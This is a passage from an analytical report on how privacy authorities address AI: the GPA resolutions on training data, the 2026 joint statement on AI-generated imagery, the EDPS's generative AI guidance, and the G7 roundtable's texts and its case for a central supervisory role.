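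Some of the enforcement also came before the resolution. Japan's authority sent OpenAI a notice in June 2023, requesting safeguards for sensitive data and an explanation in Japanese of why it used personal information. A network of Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese authorities began a coordinated action on ChatGPT that August. The Global Privacy Assembly also lists a Korean fine on OpenAI of 3.6 million won, about 2,400 euros, but that was for failing to report a data breach connected with its payment system. These cases support the claim that authorities could already act under existing law, but they are weaker evidence that the resolution led anyone to act.

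In September 2025 the members of the Global Privacy Assembly returned to training data with the *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025). Australia's authority sponsored it, and the EDPS was one of 15 co-sponsors. The authorities of Germany, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom had co-sponsored the 2023 resolution but did not co-sponsor the 2025 one. Ireland's authority was a new co-sponsor, which is significant because, as noyb points out, most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters there. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

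The eight principles of 2025 largely repeat those of 2023, but they apply specifically to training, from the first stage to later fine-tuning. Developers should consider whether they can train a model without personal data. The members were also concerned about companies that extract data from existing models without a legal basis. The new text is softer on accuracy, requiring "reasonable steps" and allowing that disclaimers may be appropriate. It provides that people should be able to "request deletion", but still doesn't settle what happens to a trained model.

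The final commitments are firmer than those of 2023. The members agreed that everyone who uses personal data to train AI "must adhere" to data protection principles and laws. The 2023 resolution had left this demand out of its closing part. They also resolved to coordinate enforcement themselves, whereas in 2023 they had called on members to do so. But they admitted that authorities have few resources compared with the companies they regulate, and the resolution provides no new ones.

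The joint statement on AI-generated imagery of 23 February 2026 deals with a narrower harm. In 2023 the members mentioned deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, only as a form of misuse that companies should assess and reduce. By 2026, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, image generators built into social media could be used to create intimate or defamatory pictures of real people without their consent. The 61 signatories want companies to build in safeguards, be open about what their systems can do and give children extra protection. They also want people to have an effective way to get harmful images removed.

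The GPA's working group on enforcement cooperation coordinated the statement, but it is not a GPA resolution. The EDPS signed in its own name. Pearl Cohen's *61 Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery* lists it separately from the EDPB, whose chair signed for that body. No US authority signed, as GRIP's *Global data regulators raise privacy concerns over AI-generated imagery* noted. The statement has already had a small effect on how binding law is interpreted, because the EDPB cites it in the draft scraping guidelines to support the point that scraping must have a lawful purpose.

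### The EDPS's guidance for the EU institutions

The EDPS first published guidance on generative AI for the EU institutions in June 2024 and revised it in October 2025. The current version cites the 2023 resolution, including its list of four activities for which an organisation must identify a legal ground. It also covers each of the main principles, from purpose to individual rights.

The institutions face stricter conditions on lawful basis than private developers. Their own data protection regulation does not let them rely on legitimate interest. They would usually have to show that they need the data for a public task laid down in EU law, which is difficult for something as broad as training a language model. The EDPS also considers valid consent hard to obtain when an institution collects data on a large scale or from someone other than the person concerned.

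The EDPS has softened its tone on scraping, however. In the 2024 version, it recalled that it had cautioned against scraping personal data and warned that this might not comply with the principles of minimisation and accuracy. In 2025 it wrote that scraping is not prohibited in itself, but still recommended other sources where possible. The later advice is more useful because it sets out the legal obstacles and suggests safeguards, such as limiting collection to data that people have clearly made public.

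The guidance is less demanding than the resolution on impact assessments. The members wanted an assessment before any personal data was used for training, whereas the EDPS follows the EU regulation, which requires one only if the risk to people is likely to be high. The difference may be small in practice, because the use of new technology is one factor in favour of an assessment, and the EDPS recommends a separate risk assessment for generative AI in any case.

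The guidance goes further than the resolution by advising institutions to reconsider using a system if they can't maintain its accuracy. In one example, an institution examines a product that scores job applicants, finds a possible bias and decides not to use the product until the evidence improves.

Institutions also have to check that a model they deploy was not developed through unlawful use of personal data. This gives the EDPS some indirect influence over private developers, because a vendor that wants to sell to the Commission may have to explain where its training data came from. But an institution can rarely inspect that data, so the reliability of the check depends on the documents the vendor provides.

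## The G7 statements and the role of privacy authorities in governing AI

Four months before the GPA adopted its resolution on generative AI, the much smaller G7 roundtable of data protection authorities took nearly the same position. The roundtable consists of the authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus two bodies for the EU, which Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, lists as the Chair of the EDPB and the EDPS.

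Five of the nine participants work under EU data protection law, which the communiqués don't make obvious. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communique* (2021) describes the participants as the regulators of "the seven most advanced digital economies", and their latest communiqué (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2026) calls them the authorities "of the G7 member countries". Neither text names the EDPS or the EDPB, but other documents show that the EDPS takes part. The EDPS's *G7 Roundtable 2024* (2024) records that Wiewiórowski took part in Rome, the EDPS's annual report says that it attended the 2025 meeting in Ottawa, and the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026) lists both EU bodies as members at the time of the Paris meeting in June 2026.

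The country that holds the G7 presidency supplies the roundtable's chair. Three working groups, on cross-border data flows, emerging technologies and enforcement, prepare documents during the year. According to the CNIL's *G7 2026* (2026), one of the roundtable's aims is to seek common positions "as far as possible".

G7 texts, unlike the GPA's, don't list their sponsors. The communiqués sometimes record which authority led a document, which is usually the only clue to who wrote it. Nine participants can agree on a text faster than 140 can, but a single reluctant participant probably has more influence in the smaller group. That participant is most likely to be the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which abstained on the GPA's 2025 resolutions on human oversight and on training data. According to a footnote to the 2024 Rome documents, one of the FTC's five commissioners represented it. The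 footnote gives no reason for noting this, but it may have been included because a single commissioner can't commit the whole agency.

Like GPA resolutions, G7 texts have no legal force. Fewer authorities endorse them, but those authorities regulate some of the largest markets for AI products.

### The texts from 2021 to 2026

AI was on the agenda from the first meeting, which the British authority hosted online in September 2021. The participants agreed to advocate for a "central role" for themselves in the future governance of AI. They also called for "red lines" against systems incompatible with fundamental rights, without saying which systems they meant. The CNIL's *Membership and outcomes* (2026) shows that the 2022 meeting in Germany dealt mainly with regulatory developments and data flows.

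The G7 data protection and privacy authorities discussed AI again in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023. Their *Communiqué* (2023) covers the whole meeting, and their *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) sets out their position on the technology. Italy's authority, the Garante, had recently suspended generative AI services in the country over a possible breach of the GDPR. It lifted the suspension after improvements in transparency and in people's ability to exercise their rights, but its investigation was still open.

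The Tokyo statement is addressed to developers and providers, who must comply with existing law and should build privacy into their products from the design stage, recording their choices in an impact assessment. They should also ensure that organisations deploying their systems can comply. That would help, for example, a school that has bought a chatbot and can't find out what data trained it. The authorities listed eight areas of concern, from the legal authority for using personal data, particularly children's, to the division of responsibility when one model is built on another.

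Much of this reappeared in the GPA resolution that the EDPS sponsored in October. Both texts state, in nearly the same words, that existing law already applies. The G7 authorities had named three things that need a legal basis: training datasets, people's interactions with the system and its output. The GPA's list of four looks like the same list with data collection separated from training. The EDPS belonged to both groups, but so did several of the resolution's co-sponsors, so the overlap doesn't show who brought the wording into the resolution.

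In Rome in October 2024, the roundtable adopted two statements on AI. According to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs’ Communiqué* (2024), the Italian and Canadian authorities led the one about children. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024) describes three kinds of risk:

- Automated decisions. Children and the adults who look after them may not know enough about a decision to challenge it.
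- Manipulation. A child may bond with an AI toy or companion and tell it sensitive things, or follow its suggestions. The authorities included deepfakes here, among them fake nude images of real children.
- Training. Developers may use children's data that they have scraped from public pages or captured from connected devices.

The requests were more specific than those of 2023. The authorities asked developers and users of AI to reduce the risks of addiction and manipulation and to protect children from commercial profiling. They also asked them to document limits on the use of children's data in training and on what a model may produce, and to consider building separate tools for children. The authorities wanted standards for AI products to take account of children, and innovation policy to promote digital literacy. Some of this goes beyond data protection in the ordinary sense, since a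 toy could make a child dependent on it while handling the child's data lawfully.

In the second Rome statement, the authorities told policymakers that privacy authorities, "by design, must be included in the governance" of AI. They asked nothing of companies in it.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities changed their tone in Ottawa. *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025) mentions AI only once, and much of it is an economic argument that privacy creates trust, which leads people to adopt new products. The authorities asked organisations to check whether they need personal data at all, assess and keep reassessing the risks, and design for privacy even where no law requires it. For children, they suggested limiting tracking, avoiding deceptive design and obtaining parental consent for some uses of data.

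The authorities also expressed confidence that new technology can always fulfil its promise by some "pragmatic, operationalizable, and privacy-respectful path". This is hard to reconcile with the red lines of 2021. If some AI systems are incompatible with fundamental rights, no such path exists for them, and the authorities would have to reject them.

The Ottawa meeting addressed AI mainly through its work programme. The communiqué of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) lists agentic AI and how organisations should vet outside technology suppliers among the topics for their emerging technologies group.

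A year later in Paris, the authorities discussed agentic AI but adopted no statement on it. Their communiqué lists the systems' autonomy, complicated supply chains, automated decisions and reduced human intervention as possible problems, and commits the authorities only to keep sharing information. On deepfakes, they "take note" of steps some of them had taken, such as enforcement action and encouraging parents to post fewer pictures of their children. One formal text from Paris was on children's privacy and connected home devices, and the other was on age assurance, meaning ways of checking or estimating a user's age. In the second, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published, the authorities warned that indiscriminate age checks could themselves put people's rights at risk.

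The communiqué's passage on deepfakes is much milder than the February 2026 joint statement on AI-generated imagery, which no US authority signed. The wording may be softer because the FTC is a full participant in the roundtable, although the communiqué contains no evidence either way. The FTC will chair the next meeting, in 2027.

### Should privacy authorities supervise AI?

The second Rome statement, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), is the roundtable's fullest argument for the central role it had wanted since 2021. In July 2024, the EDPB had issued its own statement on the important role of data protection authorities in enforcing the AI Act, as Mondaq's *European regulators chime in on the interplay between data protection and AI* (2024) reported. The Act had entered into force that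 August.

The authorities' first point is that they can act now, because the laws they enforce already cover AI. The Italian suspension is good evidence for this, since the Garante obtained changes to a generative AI service more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The EDPB has since extended its ChatGPT task force to AI enforcement in general and planned a quick response team for urgent cases, according to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts statement on age assurance*.

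They also argue that personal data is at the core of AI development, so an authority can examine how a developer builds a system as well as how others use it. This would let it deal with problems "at their source", before wide deployment. To act that early, an authority has to know about a model before its public launch. The Italian case supports the claim less well, since the Garante stepped in when the services were already running.

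Privacy authorities also have relevant experience. Many already apply fairness, accountability, transparency and security, which are also principles of AI governance. They have supervised AI in face recognition, measures against tax evasion, workplaces and schools. They are also independent, which matters most when the government itself uses the AI. A ministry, for example, would not be a convincing check on face recognition by the police. But a new AI agency could be independent too, so this argument does not favour privacy authorities in particular.

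One objection to having privacy authorities govern AI is that some AI harms involve no personal data. If a model gives a factory bad advice about a chemical process and this leads to an explosion, a data protection authority has no legal basis for investigating. The Rome statement deals with a less extreme case. The authorities accept that AI can expose people to stereotyping and discrimination "even when not directly processing their respective personal data", and conclude that data protection is more critical than ever.

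That conclusion needs further argument. If a developer trained a model on other people's data, an authority can investigate the training. But the rights to access, correction and erasure belong to the people in the dataset, and the person who suffers the discrimination may not be one of them. The authorities' description of personal data as "a core component" of AI is easier to defend, because it allows for other components and other regulators.

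To supervise AI systems under the AI Act, the EDPS has had to build up expertise in AI technologies, data computing, health and safety risks and technical standards, which suggests that experience with personal data is not enough for the role. Any other authority would also have gaps. A product safety agency, for example, would know about standards and testing but would have to learn about fundamental rights.

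The authorities asked for sufficient staff and funds in 2021 and again in 2024. A country that gives AI supervision to its privacy authority saves the cost of setting up a new agency, but without extra budget, the authority has to take staff away from its existing cases.

Overlap with other regulators is harder to resolve. The G7 authorities accept that they need to cooperate with those responsible for competition, electronic communications and consumer protection, but they want to be "at the forefront". If an AI regulator told a bank to test its credit model for ethnic bias, the bank would need to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity, which privacy law makes difficult. A privacy authority would understand this legal obstacle best, but it might be too slow to look for a way around it, and nobody would be well placed to overrule it if it were in charge.

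The EDPS's two roles still overlap even though one office holds both. The EDPS separates them partly so that its AI side can cooperate efficiently with authorities that protect fundamental rights, and the EDPS is itself one of those authorities. It also belongs to an EU advisory group on digital markets that in 2025 endorsed a joint paper on how the various rules on AI interact.

EU governments have raised the concern about innovation, most recently when the Council backed an explicit right for AI developers to rely on legitimate interest. Some privacy authorities have acknowledged part of this concern. In Seoul in September 2025, twenty of them signed a joint statement promising to clarify the legal bases for using data in AI and to reduce legal uncertainty for innovators, according to CADE's *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI*. The promise suggests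 that they did not consider the law clear enough already.

The Ottawa statement says that privacy helps innovation by creating trust, but gives no figures to support this. The claim is plausible for products that people choose, because someone who distrusts a smart speaker can decide not to buy it. It is less convincing for training data, because the people whose posts a developer scrapes are often not its customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

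In October 2025 the EDPS launched a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, in which EU institutions can test an AI system under its guidance before they deploy it. The aim is to find legal problems while they are still easy to fix. Participation is voluntary and open only to EU institutions, so private companies that find the rules unclear cannot use it.

The privacy authorities make a good case for a guaranteed place in AI supervision. Their case for leading it is weaker because it depends on how many of the serious harms turn out to involve personal data.

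### What the EDPS does and says in its own name

None of the G7 roundtable's communiqués of 2024, 2025 and 2026 credits the EDPS with leading a text or chairing a working group, so the G7 statements on AI count as texts adopted by a body it belongs to. The communiqués credit the Italian and Canadian authorities with leading the statement on children, the Canadian authority with leading a paper on terminology, and the United Kingdom's authority with leading the work on synthetic data and later on connected home devices. The Canadian authority chaired the emerging technologies group, followed by the United Kingdom's. The Rome communiqué does not name a leader for the statement on trustworthy AI.

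The EDPS's documented contributions to the G7 work are smaller. In November 2023 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the British authority, which the Rome communiqué lists as progress on enforcement cooperation. Wiewiórowski also spoke on a panel in Tokyo the day after the 2023 statement, before more than 250 privacy lawyers, consultants and journalists, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium*.

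In Rome, Wiewiórowski said he wanted to help shape the global debate on AI, and he called the roundtable an opportunity "to promote EU data protection standards on the world stage". This is more ambitious than the exchange of knowledge that the EDPS emphasises in its AI Act strategy. The aim in the annual report for 2025, to raise data protection standards worldwide, is closer to Wiewiórowski's. The report also gives a practical reason, that the challenges of governing AI cross borders.

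The EDPS pursues this aim partly as a data protection authority, working in the GPA, the G7 roundtable and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. At the Council of Europe, it represents the GPA before the committee for Convention 108, a data protection treaty. It says this role involves informing the committee about the GPA's work and advocating compatibility with EU standards. These tasks may sometimes conflict, since most of the world's privacy authorities don't apply EU law and might prefer a representative with no regional standard to promote.

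As a supervisor under the AI Act, the EDPS is a full member of the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, which UNESCO leads. It also contributed to HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was part of the EU delegation to the committee that produced both HUDERIA and the first binding international treaty on AI. Here too, the record does not show which passages the EDPS wrote.

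In its *International Organisations Workshop 2026*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls itself the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority", although its AI powers cover only the EU institutions. The EDPS's *Newsletter (120)* (2026) summarises a Europe Day blog post by the EDPS Secretary General, Leonardo Cervera Navas. He compared the need for shared rules on AI with the beginnings of European integration, and presented the EDPS as leading by example, with its sandbox and its network of AI contacts in the EU institutions.

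The EDPS has given more concrete advice on trade. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU sign a digital trade agreement with South Korea. The agreement limits the reasons for which regulators may demand access to a company's source code, and the EDPS recommended adding the protection of personal data to those reasons. Without that change, the agreement could prevent a privacy authority from obtaining the source code of an AI product it is investigating.
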